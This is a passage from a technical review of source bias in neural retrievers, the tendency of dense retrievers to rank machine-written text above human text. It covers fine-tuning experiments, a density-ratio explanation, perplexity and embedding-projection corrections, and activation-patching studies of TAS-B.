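Xion and Nejdl compared the preferences of four unsupervised retrievers before and after several kinds of fine-tuning. Two of the retrievers belong to the AugTriever family, which learns from automatically generated queries. The table gives Relative Δ at the top rank, and negative values mean machine text ranks higher. The last two columns are for retrievers fine-tuned on the human or machine version of the collection named in each row.

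| Retriever | Collection | Before fine-tuning | After MS MARCO | After human version | After machine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| Contriever | NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| E5 | SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| E5 | NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+ | SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
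| AugTriever TQGen+ | NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever All | SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
| AugTriever All | NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

Before fine-tuning, four of the eight values favour human text and four favour machine text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every retriever inherits a preference for machine text from pre-training. After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight favour machine text.

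Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings toward machine text, but only five of the eight values moved in that direction. The other three started strongly in favour of machine text and moved toward human text. Training on MS MARCO seems to give retrievers a similar preference wherever they start, rather than adding a fixed amount to their initial preference.

Some of the large values are based on few queries. After training on MS MARCO, AugTriever TQGen+ ranked the correct human-written document first for 9 of SciFact's 300 queries (3.0%) and the correct machine-written version first for 20 (6.7%). Before that training, the figures were 21.7% and 24.3%, so the training also made it a much worse retriever.

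The last two columns give the cleanest comparison because their queries and labels are the same and only the wording of the documents differs. In all eight rows, training on the machine version gave a lower value than training on the human version. For Contriever on NQ320K, the difference was 146 points.

Huang and colleagues tested more models, running 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels always favoured machine text. Five general-purpose embedding models, whose training mixes several tasks, favoured it in 29 of 70 model-dataset combinations, and three unsupervised retrievers did so in 16 of 42. The general-purpose group is an imperfect control because its training data may include relevance labels. One of its members, GTE, favoured machine text on 13 of the 14 datasets.

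After fine-tuning on MS MARCO, the three unsupervised retrievers favoured machine text in 38 of 42 retriever-dataset combinations, up from 16. This table shows their average ΔNDSR@5 over the 14 datasets, followed by the average of the absolute values.

| Retriever | Average before | Average after | Average size before | Average size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +0.02 | −0.07 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
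| E5 | −0.02 | −0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| SimCSE | +0.17 | −0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Fine-tuning made the preferences more uniform in direction but no larger. SimCSE is built on BERT, the kind of model that Wang and colleagues consider the source of the preference, yet before fine-tuning it favoured human text on 13 of the 14 datasets. After fine-tuning, it favoured human text on none of them.

These results support the label account, but it does not explain the size of the preferences in unsupervised models. Huang and colleagues reason that unsupervised training should teach no preference based on style, because it draws positives and negatives from the same raw text. That fits the mixed signs of the preferences, but they can be large in either direction.

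### What distinguishes the positives

A ranking model can learn to prefer machine text from relevance labels only if the passages labeled relevant resemble machine text. In MS MARCO, Huang and colleagues compared passages labeled relevant to at least one training query with all the others. The relevant passages had perplexity 0.214 standard deviations lower and used slightly rarer words, a difference of 0.047 standard deviations. Machine rewrites differ from human passages in the same two ways. The perplexity difference also appeared in the other collections where the researchers could measure it.

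Positives often seem to come from edited, answer-like text, while the pool of possible negatives is more varied and less polished. The exact negatives used to train most published retrievers are unavailable, so this comparison describes the collection, not any particular retriever's training data.

### Why contrastive training absorbs such differences

In contrastive training, the retriever has to tell the positive from the negatives. It does this best if the scores reflect the actual chance that each passage is the positive. By Bayes' rule, that chance depends on how common such a passage is among positives compared with negatives. If p₊ is the distribution of positives and p₋ that of negatives, the best possible score is

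s(q, d) = log [ p₊(d | q) / p₋(d | q) ] + a constant for the query

Huang and colleagues split this ratio into a part for the document's content, M, and a part for features of its wording, A:

s(q, d) = log [ p₊(M | q) / p₋(M | q) ] + log [ p₊(A | q, M) / p₋(A | q, M) ] + constant

Suppose that, among passages with the same content, 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives are fluent. The second term is then log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, for a fluent passage and log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, for a rough one. The best scorer therefore gives a fluent passage 0.81 more than a rough one with the same content. If half of each group were fluent, the term would be zero for both.

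The argument applies to any feature that separates positives from negatives, and using the feature helps the retriever predict the labels. Relying on it becomes a fault when the labels reflect something other than true relevance, or when the retriever ranks documents for which the feature no longer correlates with relevance.

The formula describes a model with unlimited capacity and data, and an actual retriever can only approximate it with a dot product. The formula also requires positives and negatives with the same content to differ in wording. The gap of 0.214 was measured without holding content fixed, as Huang and colleagues point out, so differences in subject may account for part of it.

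We can estimate the contribution of perplexity alone from the measured gaps. If perplexity followed a bell curve of equal width in both groups, the best score would rise by 0.214 for each standard deviation that perplexity falls. A typical machine rewrite is 0.274 standard deviations lower, so its score would rise by 0.214 × 0.274, or about 0.06. That would multiply its odds of being the positive by only 1.06. Word rarity would add less than 0.01 to the score. Either other properties of machine text matter more, or passages with the same content differ more than these averages show. Huang and colleagues describe perplexity and word rarity as only two examples of properties that may be numerous and hard to separate.

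### Changing only the negatives

If the density-ratio argument is right, the preference should weaken when the negatives are worded like the positives. Huang and colleagues tested this by training BERT retrievers on MS MARCO, varying only the negatives.

| Source of the negatives | Average ΔNDSR@5 | Average NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Positives of other queries in the batch | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| The same, plus one difficult passage from the whole collection | −0.097 | 0.493 |
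| One difficult passage from the whole collection | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| A difficult passage from among other queries' positives | −0.023 | 0.478 |

In the first row, every negative is also a positive for some other query. Over many batches, a fluent passage is a negative about as often as it is a positive, so fluency does not help the retriever. The remaining preference is small, with seven datasets favouring machine text and seven favouring human text. TREC-COVID, at −0.182, accounts for more than half of the total.

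The second and third rows use passages from the wider collection, and the preference for machine text is more than four times as strong there as in the first row. The first two training schemes differed clearly in each of three runs with different random seeds, but the gap between the second and third was always small.

The difficulty of the negatives does not by itself cause the increase. The negatives in the last row are difficult, because BM25 ranks them high for the query, but they were chosen only from other queries' positives. With these negatives, the preference was as weak as in the first row.

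This experiment is the strongest evidence for the label account, because the researchers changed the training themselves and kept the pre-trained model the same. Huang and colleagues caution that changing the negatives also changes how much their topics overlap with the query and how many of them are relevant but unmarked. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of perplexity, because passages marked relevant for other queries resemble the positives in every property that led editors to choose them, including how well they stand alone.

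### The two directions in embedding space

Huang and colleagues also looked for the preference inside the embeddings. They subtracted the embedding of each human passage from that of its machine rewrite and averaged the differences to get a machine-minus-human direction. They computed a positive-minus-negative direction from MS MARCO, pairing each passage marked relevant with one of BM25's top ten results for the same query.

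If the retriever represents machine text like a positive, these directions should have a high cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in 768 dimensions almost always have a similarity between −0.108 and +0.108. The similarity between the two averages was above 0.108 in most collections, but near or below it in a few.

A retriever's embeddings are not spread evenly in all directions, so comparison with random vectors is a weak test. The researchers therefore also repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time flipping the sign of randomly chosen machine-minus-human differences. The original similarity, averaged over the datasets, was higher than in any of these repetitions.

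The averages describe single passages poorly. Huang and colleagues report that the similarity between a passage's own difference and the average direction was typically 0.15 in one collection, and −0.22 for one passage. A similarity of 0.15 means that only about 2% of the squared length of a passage's difference lies along the average direction.

The two directions could also align partly because both represent explicit answers instead of style. Positives answer the query more often than BM25's other results do, and a machine rewrite may state an answer more explicitly than its original. Measuring the alignment in the same encoder before fine-tuning would at least show whether training on relevance labels created it.

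### Relevance priors

Valentini and colleagues showed directly that a retriever can learn a meaningless feature from labels. They built a training set of 1,000 queries with one relevant document each, and about 200,000 unjudged documents with similar topics and lengths. They added a meaningless marker to the start of 90% of the relevant documents and 10% of the others. In the test set, half of the relevant documents had the marker.

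Two small language models fine-tuned on this data were worse at retrieving relevant documents that lacked the marker. When the marker was equally common among relevant and unjudged training documents, its absence had no such effect. BM25, which does not learn from labels, was also unaffected. The density-ratio formula predicts this pattern. If 90% of relevant documents and 10% of unjudged ones have the marker, it raises a document's score by log(0.9/0.1) − log(0.1/0.9), or 4.4 points. If the shares are equal, it does not change the score.

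Valentini and colleagues looked for similar effects in bge-en-icl, a widely used retriever. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a document's embedding alone whether assessors had marked it relevant. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen relevant document above a randomly chosen unjudged one, where chance is 0.5. AUC was about 0.93 on FEVER, 0.84 on MIRACL, 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.62 on MS MARCO, but close to chance on SciFact and NFCorpus.

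Dataset construction probably explains much of this. FEVER's queries come from frequently visited Wikipedia articles, so its relevant documents tend to be about famous subjects. MIRACL's annotators wrote questions after reading the first 100 words of an article, which favours opening paragraphs. A later paragraph may begin with "he" and never name its subject.

The same classifier also provides evidence about the inheritance account. Valentini and colleagues applied it to Mistral-7B, the language model on which the retriever is built. AUC was lower than for the retriever on eight of ten datasets, and clearly lower on five, but it was already above chance on some of them. Pre-training may therefore teach the network to represent properties such as completeness or fluency, while fine-tuning may determine whether those properties raise the score.

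In another test, the researchers took 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs that the classifier rated very likely to be marked relevant and paired each with a similar paragraph rated very unlikely. They matched the pairs on ten features, including perplexity, word rarity and length, and a language model wrote four queries for each paragraph. The highly rated paragraphs were still much easier for the neural retrievers to retrieve, and the gap was considerably smaller for BM25. The neural retrievers therefore seem to have learned biases that perplexity and length do not explain.

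Valentini and colleagues did not test whether machine rewriting raises a document's rating, a test that would connect their findings to source bias. They also note that matching cannot prove causation, and that they could not separate the effect of relevance labels from that of the other tasks in the retriever's fine-tuning data.

### Conflicting results from Natural Questions

The label account does not easily explain why retrievers trained on related data favoured different kinds of text. All four of Xion and Nejdl's retrievers favoured human text after training on human documents from NQ320K. But Huang and colleagues tested a published retriever trained only on Natural Questions, the source of NQ320K, and found that it favoured machine text on all 14 datasets, with an average of −0.263.

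The published retriever was trained from BERT directly on relevance labels, and the standard recipe for this model gives each query a hard negative from all of Wikipedia. Xion and Nejdl, by contrast, started from retrievers that had already been trained contrastively, and used 30,000 question-document pairs. If their negatives were all positives of other queries, Huang and colleagues' account would predict little preference in either direction, not +96.4.

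Familiarity with the training documents may partly explain the shortcut. Training Contriever on the human-written version of NQ320K raised its NDCG@1 from 23.5 to 41.7 on human-written documents and lowered it from 19.6 to 14.6 on machine-written ones. Training it instead on the machine-written version raised the score on machine-written documents to 36.7 and lowered the score on human-written ones to 22.1.

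The density-ratio argument does not explain this preference if the negatives came from the same version as the positives, because machine authorship would not distinguish them. The retriever may instead have learned to match questions to the particular wording of these documents. Researchers could check by training on one half of the collection and testing on the other. The preference would disappear if the retriever had learned only the wording of individual documents, but remain if it had learned something about human or machine style in general.

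## Removing the shortcut's effect from the score

Changing the negatives to reduce the preference for machine text requires retraining the retriever. Two other methods use less compute and leave the trained network unchanged. Wang and colleagues subtract an estimated effect of perplexity from each relevance score, and Huang and colleagues remove one component from each document's embedding. Both methods usually reduce source bias, but this reduction is weaker evidence about the cause of the bias than it seems.

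### Causal Diagnosis and Correction

The method of Wang and colleagues, called Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC), has four steps:

1. Take 128 pairs of a query and a relevant human document from the training data of DL19, and have Llama-2 rewrite the documents.
2. Score both versions with the retriever, measure their perplexity with BERT, and estimate the coefficient β₂ by two-stage least squares, with source as the instrument.
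3. For each new query, calculate corrected score = score − β₂ × perplexity.
4. Put the top ten documents in order of their corrected scores.

Because β₂ is normally negative, the correction raises every document's score, and it raises the scores of the least predictable documents most. It doesn't use a document's source, so it also works when the source is unknown. Perplexity doesn't depend on the query, so a search engine can compute it in advance and store it with the embeddings. Wang and colleagues report that correcting more than ten candidates further weakens the preference for machine text but may slightly lower ranking quality.

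In this invented example, documents A and B are relevant to the query and exist in two versions. Document C is an irrelevant human-written page full of jargon.

| Document | Score | Perplexity | Corrected score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, machine | 84 | 1.6 | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| A, human | 81 | 2.0 | 101 | 2 | 2 |
| B, machine | 79 | 1.5 | 94 | 3 | 4 |
| B, human | 76 | 1.7 | 93 | 4 | 5 |
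| C, human | 75 | 2.7 | 102 | 5 | 1 |

The machine versions of A and B average 3 points higher in score and 0.3 lower in perplexity, so β₂ is 3/−0.3, or −10. The correction puts the human version above the rewrite for A but not for B, whose versions differ by only 0.2 in perplexity. It also moves the irrelevant page from last place to first, because it adds the same bonus for unusual vocabulary whether or not the page answers the query.

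### Results on three collections

Wang and colleagues estimated each retriever's coefficient on DL19 and used it on all three collections. The table shows Relative Δ over the top three results before and after correction, averaged over five random samples of 128 pairs. Negative values mean the retriever favours machine text.

| Retriever | DL19 | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −23.68 → +5.90 | −39.58 → −18.40 | −2.85 → +29.19 |
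| RoBERTa | −36.32 → +4.45 | −48.14 → −10.51 | −30.90 → +32.13 |
| ANCE | −21.03 → +34.95 | −33.59 → −1.94 | −1.57 → +26.26 |
| TAS-B | −49.17 → −9.97 | −73.36 → −37.42 | −1.90 → +23.48 |
| Contriever | −21.93 → −5.33 | −62.26 → −31.33 | −6.96 → +1.63 |
| coCondenser | −18.99 → +9.60 | −67.95 → −45.39 | −5.95 → +1.06 |

All 18 values moved toward human text, and 13 ended up closer to zero. On SCIDOCS, however, the average size of the bias rose from 8.4 to 19.0. Three retrievers that had almost no preference on that dataset ended up strongly favouring human text. Wang and colleagues report that all 18 changes are statistically significant, but their test does not distinguish a bias that shrank from one that reversed and grew.

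Part of the problem on SCIDOCS is that the coefficients came from DL19. For the four retrievers that overshot, the published DL19 coefficient is between 2.3 and 4.4 times as large as the SCIDOCS one. This mismatch is not the whole explanation, since coCondenser has a similar one and did not overshoot. It also doesn't explain ANCE's +34.95 on DL19, where the coefficient came from DL19 itself. One possible reason is that the correction balances average scores, whereas Relative Δ depends on the top of the list. If human documents vary more in perplexity than machine ones, the least predictable human documents get the largest bonuses and may fill the top places.

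The results also depend on which 128 pairs go into the estimate. ANCE's corrected value on DL19 had a standard deviation of 11.5 across the five samples. For coCondenser, the average was 9.6 and the standard deviation was 8.5, so a single sample could leave that retriever with almost no bias or about twice the average.

Ranking quality usually changed little. NDCG@3 fell by less than two points in most cases, and only four of the 18 changes were significant. One of those was a gain for BERT on DL19, from 75.92 to 77.65. But BERT's score on TREC-COVID fell from 53.72 to 45.88, a loss of about 15%. A search engine would be unlikely to accept that loss when the bias fell by only half.

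The DL19 coefficients greatly reduced the bias of RoBERTa and ANCE on TREC-COVID, which fits poorly with the perplexity explanation. The two models' coefficients on TREC-COVID itself were positive, though not significant, so a correction based on them would have pushed the rankings further toward machine text.

Wang and colleagues note that CDC affects simple models such as BERT more than stronger retrievers such as Contriever. They suggest that better contrastive training separates highly relevant documents more clearly from the rest, so a small correction seldom changes their order. ANCE does not fit this explanation well. It was designed to learn from difficult negatives, yet its bias on DL19 changed by 56 points, more than any other retriever's.

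### Rewrites by other language models

Wang and colleagues tested whether the correction works on text from other language models by applying the same coefficients to SciFact, mixed in turn with rewrites by Llama-2, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral. The correction shifted the retrievers' preference toward human text in all 24 combinations of retriever and language model, and brought the bias closer to zero in 19 of them. NDCG@3 never fell by more than 1.4 points.

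The correction cannot detect whether there is a bias to remove. BERT had almost no preference between human documents and Mistral's rewrites (+0.73), but CDC gave it a clear preference for human text (+13.07). With GPT-3.5's rewrites, its bias went from −5.03 to +18.08. Wang and colleagues point out that users can adjust the coefficient, and that a larger one favours human text more. Some value would therefore bring the bias close to zero in almost any collection, but finding it requires a sample of documents whose sources are known.

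### Removing a direction from the embeddings

Huang and colleagues do not choose a feature to correct. They scale the average machine-minus-human difference between embeddings to length 1, which gives a direction n, and remove the part of every passage embedding v that lies along n:

v′ = v − (v · n) n

The query embedding q stays the same, so the new score is

q · v′ = q · v − (q · n)(v · n)

This has the same form as CDC, with v · n in place of perplexity and q · n in place of the coefficient. The main difference is that the coefficient varies by query.

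For example, let n be (0.6, 0.8), and let a human passage have the embedding (2, 1) and its rewrite (2.6, 1.8), so that the two differ by exactly n. For the query (1, 1), the human passage scores 3 and the rewrite scores 4.4. After the projection, both have the embedding (0.8, −0.6) and a score of 0.2. The projection removes the gap, but it also removes most of the human passage's original score, including any part of it that came from content.

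To avoid fitting the direction to the collection under test, Huang and colleagues estimated it from 1,100 pairs, 100 from each of 11 other collections. Across five datasets, the average ΔNDSR@5 shrank in magnitude from −0.093 to −0.009 for ANCE, leaving 10% of the bias, and from −0.150 to −0.098 for TAS-B, leaving 65%.

For ANCE, the average preference across all 14 datasets after projection is 13% of the original. This overstates the reduction, because preferences for human and machine text have opposite signs and cancel in the average. The preference on SciFact went from −0.025 to +0.095, while the one on Climate-FEVER was still −0.131. Averaging absolute values instead leaves 39%.

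Huang and colleagues also ran their own version of CDC on the five datasets. This table gives the average absolute ΔNDSR@5, with the percentage of the original in brackets.

| Retriever | Original | After projection | After CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 0.093 | 0.013 (14.0%) | 0.078 (83.4%) |
| coCondenser | 0.142 | 0.074 (52.3%) | 0.091 (64.2%) |
| DRAGON | 0.105 | 0.070 (66.5%) | 0.068 (64.8%) |
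| RetroMAE | 0.123 | 0.059 (47.6%) | 0.060 (48.5%) |
| TAS-B | 0.150 | 0.098 (65.4%) | 0.099 (66.2%) |

Overall, projection leaves 51.2% of the bias and CDC leaves 64.5%. Most of projection's advantage comes from ANCE. For the other four retrievers together, the figures are about 58% and 61%.

Projection also reduced the size of the bias on rewrites by Qwen3-32B in 23 of 25 combinations of retriever and dataset. Depending on the retriever, 24% to 52% of the bias remained.

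Removing a single direction cannot eliminate the whole preference, because rewriting moves different passages in different directions. Huang and colleagues suggest removing several directions, chosen to preserve relevance. They found that the machine-minus-human direction partly aligns with the direction from negatives to positives, so removing even this one direction may also remove information that helps the retriever find good answers. ΔNDSR does not measure relevance, so it would not show such a loss.

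The direction also does not identify which feature causes the preference, because it combines everything that rewriting tends to change, including predictability, length, vocabulary and how explicitly a passage states its answer. This combination is still useful for a correction, which does not need to separate the features.

### Why a reduced bias proves little

On the data used to estimate it, CDC always closes the average score gap between human and machine text. As with length, the instrument gives a coefficient c = score gap / Z gap for any property Z whose average differs between the two sources. After subtracting c × Z from every score, the average gap is

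score gap − c × Z gap = 0

This holds whatever Z is. In the example of documents A and B, the human and machine versions both average 97 after the correction for perplexity. Suppose the human versions have 200 words and the machine versions 170. A correction for length would use a coefficient of 3/−30, or −0.1, and bring both averages to 98.5. Subtracting a multiple of the number of capital letters would also close the gap if that number differed between the sources. Some retrievers convert all text to lower case before encoding it, so capital letters cannot affect their scores, but this correction would still close the gap.

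Projection has the same property. The average difference between the calibration pairs lies entirely along n, so removing n eliminates their average score gap for every query.

Results on new collections are more informative. A length correction would transfer badly because the average gap on TREC-COVID is half a point, and BERT's length coefficient from DL19 would shift it by about 35 points. A perplexity correction transfers better because the perplexity gap is similar in all three collections. But any property that separates machine text from human text equally well in every collection would also transfer, including the output of a machine-text detector.

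On SciFact, CDC changed Contriever's Relative Δ from −2.87 to +1.07. But Xion and Nejdl found no tendency for Contriever to score the more predictable text in a SciFact pair higher in their agreement test, which used a different measure of perplexity. A correction can succeed without support from individual pairs because a bonus for unpredictable text can lift human documents as a group, even if predictability did not decide which text in each pair scored higher.

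### Tests that could single out perplexity

A collection without machine text would be a better test. If retrievers relied on perplexity before machine text became common, as Wang and colleagues believe, the correction should improve rankings in that collection by placing low-perplexity pages that answer the query poorly further down. It should also improve them more than the same procedure applied to length or capital letters.

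Removing a real shortcut could lower NDCG if the documents marked relevant are more fluent than equally relevant unmarked ones. A test of the correction would therefore need assessors to judge the documents that it moves up or down.

They could also score two kinds of comparison separately, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) does for models that choose the better of two chatbot replies. The study separates cases where the better reply has more of a suspect feature, such as length, from those where it has less. Existing corrections for length often raised accuracy when the better reply was shorter but lowered it when the better reply was longer. The study's own method adjusts neurons associated with each feature. For length, word overlap and exclamation marks, it improved accuracy on the cases that run against the bias while maintaining overall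 accuracy, but for the number of paragraphs, it lowered accuracy on those cases.

For a ranker, we would split the document pairs into those where the more relevant document has lower perplexity and those where it has higher perplexity. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and a retriever orders 90% of the first and 70% of the second correctly. If a correction changes both figures to 80%, it adds as many errors to the first group as it removes from the second. If it changes them to 89% and 80%, it has removed errors caused by something correlated with perplexity.

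To separate perplexity from those other properties, researchers need pairs of texts with the same content, length, word rarity and query words but different perplexity. A length correction cannot change the score gap in such a pair, but CDC predicts how large the gap should be. With a coefficient of −10, texts that differ by 0.4 in perplexity should differ by 4 points in score. If the measured gap is close to 4, perplexity or something closely tied to it is probably responsible. If the gap is only 1 point, most of the original coefficient came from other effects of rewriting, and the correction would give the higher-perplexity text an undeserved 3-point advantage.

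## How far a small causal graph can describe a deep network

The causal graph for source bias has six variables, while a retriever computes its scores from many thousands of internal numbers, called activations. They also permit different experiments. To change a document's perplexity, researchers must edit its words, which changes other properties too, but inside the network they can set any activation to any value and let the rest of the computation run. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that this access removes a standard obstacle to causal inference, because researchers can observe every part of a network.

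The network's own computation is also a causal graph, with arrows from the words through the layers to the score. Researchers know every arrow exactly, but no node is labelled "perplexity" or "document semantics". The small graph can summarise how scores respond to edits without matching anything inside the network. To use it to describe how the network works, researchers also have to find activations that correspond to its variables.

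### Locating term frequency in TAS-B

Researchers have tried this with term frequency in TAS-B. This retriever has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer adds to these lists, first with 12 attention heads that move information between tokens and then with a component that processes each token separately. The document's embedding is the final list for a special summary token at the start of the text.

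Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another. They tested the rule that, of two equally long documents, the one that contains a query word more often should score higher. For the query "average snowfall nyc", they added "snowfall" to the end of one copy of a document and the filler word "a" to the end of another, the baseline. They ran TAS-B on the first copy and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the baseline, replaced one activation with the saved one, and measured

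patching effect = (patched score − baseline score) / (score with added word − baseline score)

If the baseline scores 60, the copy with the added word scores 64, and the patched run scores 63, the effect is 0.75. A value of 1 means this activation alone restores the whole difference.

Chen and colleagues made such pairs from the top 100 documents for each of about 6,800 MS MARCO queries, and kept the 100 queries with the largest average change in score. The results therefore describe cases where adding a word changes the score a lot.

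In the early layers, patching had an effect at the added word and at earlier occurrences of the same word. By layers 4 and 5, the effect had moved to the summary token. Of the 72 attention heads, four stood out: 0.9 (head 9 in layer 0), 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8. Heads 0.9 and 1.6 mainly connect the added word to its other occurrences. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that these heads detect repetition and that the two later heads use this information to build up a relevance signal.

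Patching these heads restored more than the whole difference in score, so the added word's other effects in the network must partly cancel theirs. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros or averages significantly reduced performance. But the heads had a strong effect only in the 10% of documents that ranked highest for each query, and almost none in the lowest 10%, so they seem to amplify signs of relevance that are already there. Patching measures the total effect of the replaced activation, so it does not show which later components carry that effect to the score.

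### What the reproductions found

Two groups repeated the experiment. van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, found and corrected an error in the original code, which had put the filler word in the wrong place in the baseline documents. Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, used the original study's finished dataset, so their runs may share the error.

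| Result | van Marken and Petcu | Savolainen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The effect moves to the summary token in the last layers | Same result | Same result |
| Heads 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 matter when the word is at the end | Only 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 | All four |
| Effect of these heads when the word is at the start, which the original study did not report | Negative for 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 | Most heads near zero, with three of the four lowest of all |

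The finding that information moves to the summary token replicated well, but it is the least surprising result, because the score is computed from that token's final vector and anything that affects the score must eventually reach it. The attention heads are more informative because their role depends on where the word appears. A component that only counted occurrences would have a similar effect wherever the extra occurrence was.

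Chen and colleagues had also replaced every occurrence of a query word with filler and found no important heads, which they attributed to the lack of an existing relevance signal. Van Marken and Petcu offer the simpler explanation that only about 10% of the documents contained the chosen word, so the original and edited texts were identical in most pairs.

Savolainen and colleagues extended the method to document length. Adding one irrelevant word did not lower scores consistently, so they doubled each document's length by repeating "guantanamo", a word that occurred in none of the documents or queries. The baseline documents had padding instead, which the network ignores. Patching had an effect only at the summary token in the later layers, and no head had an effect comparable to those for term frequency. The repeated word also introduces an unrelated subject, so this experiment does not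 isolate length either.

They also repeated the term-frequency experiment with Spanish and Chinese translations of MS MARCO. The important token positions were similar to those in English, but no individual head stood out. They suggest that TAS-B, which was pre-trained in English, has not developed clear attention patterns for other languages. The same arrow from term frequency to the score can therefore represent different internal processes in different languages.

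### Do the graph's variables exist inside the network?

Term frequency is an easy case to test because researchers can change it by adding one word, but they still did not find a single component that represents it. When van Marken and Petcu added the same word repeatedly, different heads became important. Heads 1.0 and 1.9 had a strong negative effect, while heads 0.9 and 1.6 still had a mostly positive one. A graph with one node for term frequency combines the effects of all these heads.

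Perplexity is harder to locate because it depends on every word in a text. Wang and colleagues tried to link it to the score inside the network with a gradient theorem, but their proof does not hold. The closest existing evidence is the machine-minus-human direction in the embeddings. Huang and colleagues found that its average is similar across datasets and its patterns are similar across several retrievers. The direction therefore represents something systematic, though not necessarily perplexity.

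A classifier trained to predict perplexity from the embeddings, called a probe, could show that the information is present but not that the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. They also probed a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and found information about a pair of phrases in almost every location they tested. When they replaced activations, they found that the model used this information in only a few of those locations.

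### Can one arrow change while the others stay fixed?

Causal graphs usually assume modularity, meaning that one arrow can change without affecting the others. A correction for perplexity relies on this assumption if it is meant to remove the arrow from perplexity to the score and keep the arrows from content.

In a network, the same weights can carry several effects. Suppose that an activation h depends on whether a passage is fluent (F = 1 or 0) and whether it names its subject (N = 1 or 0):

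h = max(0, F + N − 1)

The value of h is 1 only if the passage is fluent and names its subject. If the network adds 10h to the score for a certain query, fluency adds 10 points to a passage that names its subject and nothing to one that doesn't. Lowering the weight from 10 to 5 halves the effects of both fluency and naming the subject. Removing F from the formula so that h ignores fluency sets h to zero for every passage, which removes both effects. This network therefore has no separate parts that match the small graph's separate arrows for the two properties.

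Real retrievers show signs of such sharing. In TAS-B, patching all of head 2.3 raised the score, but patching it only at the earlier occurrences of the query word lowered it. The machine-minus-human direction also partly overlaps with the direction from negatives to positives.

A correction can still work well enough if its side effects are small. Researchers have to measure them, for example by checking whether rankings of equally fluent documents get worse.

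### Are effects additive and constant?

A causal graph shows only which variables affect which others. Researchers who reduce an arrow to a single number also assume that effects are additive and constant. Wang and colleagues make both assumptions when they subtract the same multiple of perplexity from every score.

The fluency example violates additivity because the effect of fluency depends on whether the passage names its subject. Huang and colleagues split the score into a part for content and a part for wording, but they describe this sum as a first-order approximation, which leaves interactions between the two in a remainder. Such an approximation is most accurate for small changes, so it may be less accurate for a full rewrite.

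The effect of adding a query word also varies in TAS-B. When van Marken and Petcu had already added a query word once, adding it again lowered the score in about 8% of pairs. After ten additions, another one lowered it in about 39%. They excluded these pairs from further analysis, and among the rest, each addition raised the score by less as the word became more frequent. BM25 has similar diminishing returns by design, but an extra occurrence never lowers its score when document length stays the same.

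Averaging patching effects can hide such reversals. If an added word lowers the score from 60 to 58 and the patched run gives 59, the formula yields 0.5. It yields the same value if the word raises the score from 60 to 62 and the patched run gives 61. Savolainen and colleagues note that the measure assumes the added word always changes the score in the same direction. Also, when the unpatched scores with and without the word are nearly equal, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so a few pairs can dominate the average.

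### An average of zero

Effects that vary between queries follow directly from the way a dense retriever calculates its scores. If an edit changes a passage's embedding from v to v + δ, the score for query q changes by

q · (v + δ) − q · v = q · δ

The edit changes the embedding by the same vector δ for every query, but its effect on the score depends on the query. The average effect is the dot product of δ with the average query embedding, so it is zero when the two are perpendicular, even if the individual effects are large.

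Suppose rewriting a passage in more predictable words changes its embedding from (5, 5) to (6, 4), so δ is (1, −1). A rival passage scores 21 for both of these queries.

| Query embedding | Score before | Score after | Effect | Rank against the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 20 | 22 | +2 | Rises from second to first |
| (1, 3) | 20 | 18 | −2 | Stays second |
| Average | 20 | 20 | 0 | |

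Perplexity has an average effect of zero on the score, but it changes both scores and one of the rankings. A graph would be wrong if it omitted the arrow from perplexity to the score or gave that arrow a coefficient of zero. The effect depends on the query, so the analysis has to allow for an interaction between query semantics and perplexity.

Opposite preferences also cancel in published averages. Before fine-tuning, Contriever has an average ΔNDSR@5 of +0.02, yet Huang and colleagues report values of +0.280 on MS MARCO, a strong preference for human text, and −0.273 on HotpotQA, an equally strong preference for machine text. These figures measure source bias rather than the effect of perplexity, but they show why an average should be reported with the spread of the individual results.

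### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal standard for when a small graph describes a network. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. The test has three steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as a causal graph with S as a node.
2. Choose a location L in the network that might hold S.
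3. Run the network on one input, the base, but replace the activations at L with those from another input, the source. Do the same to S in the graph and compare the outputs.

With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the graph takes 4 + 5 from the source and 3 from the base, which gives 12. The network should also output 12. For all pairs of base b and source s, the requirement is

network(b, with L from s) = graph(b, with S from s)

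This swap, called an interchange intervention, is the same operation as activation patching, but here the graph predicts the exact result. Patching in TAS-B tested only whether an activation moved the score towards that of the other document.

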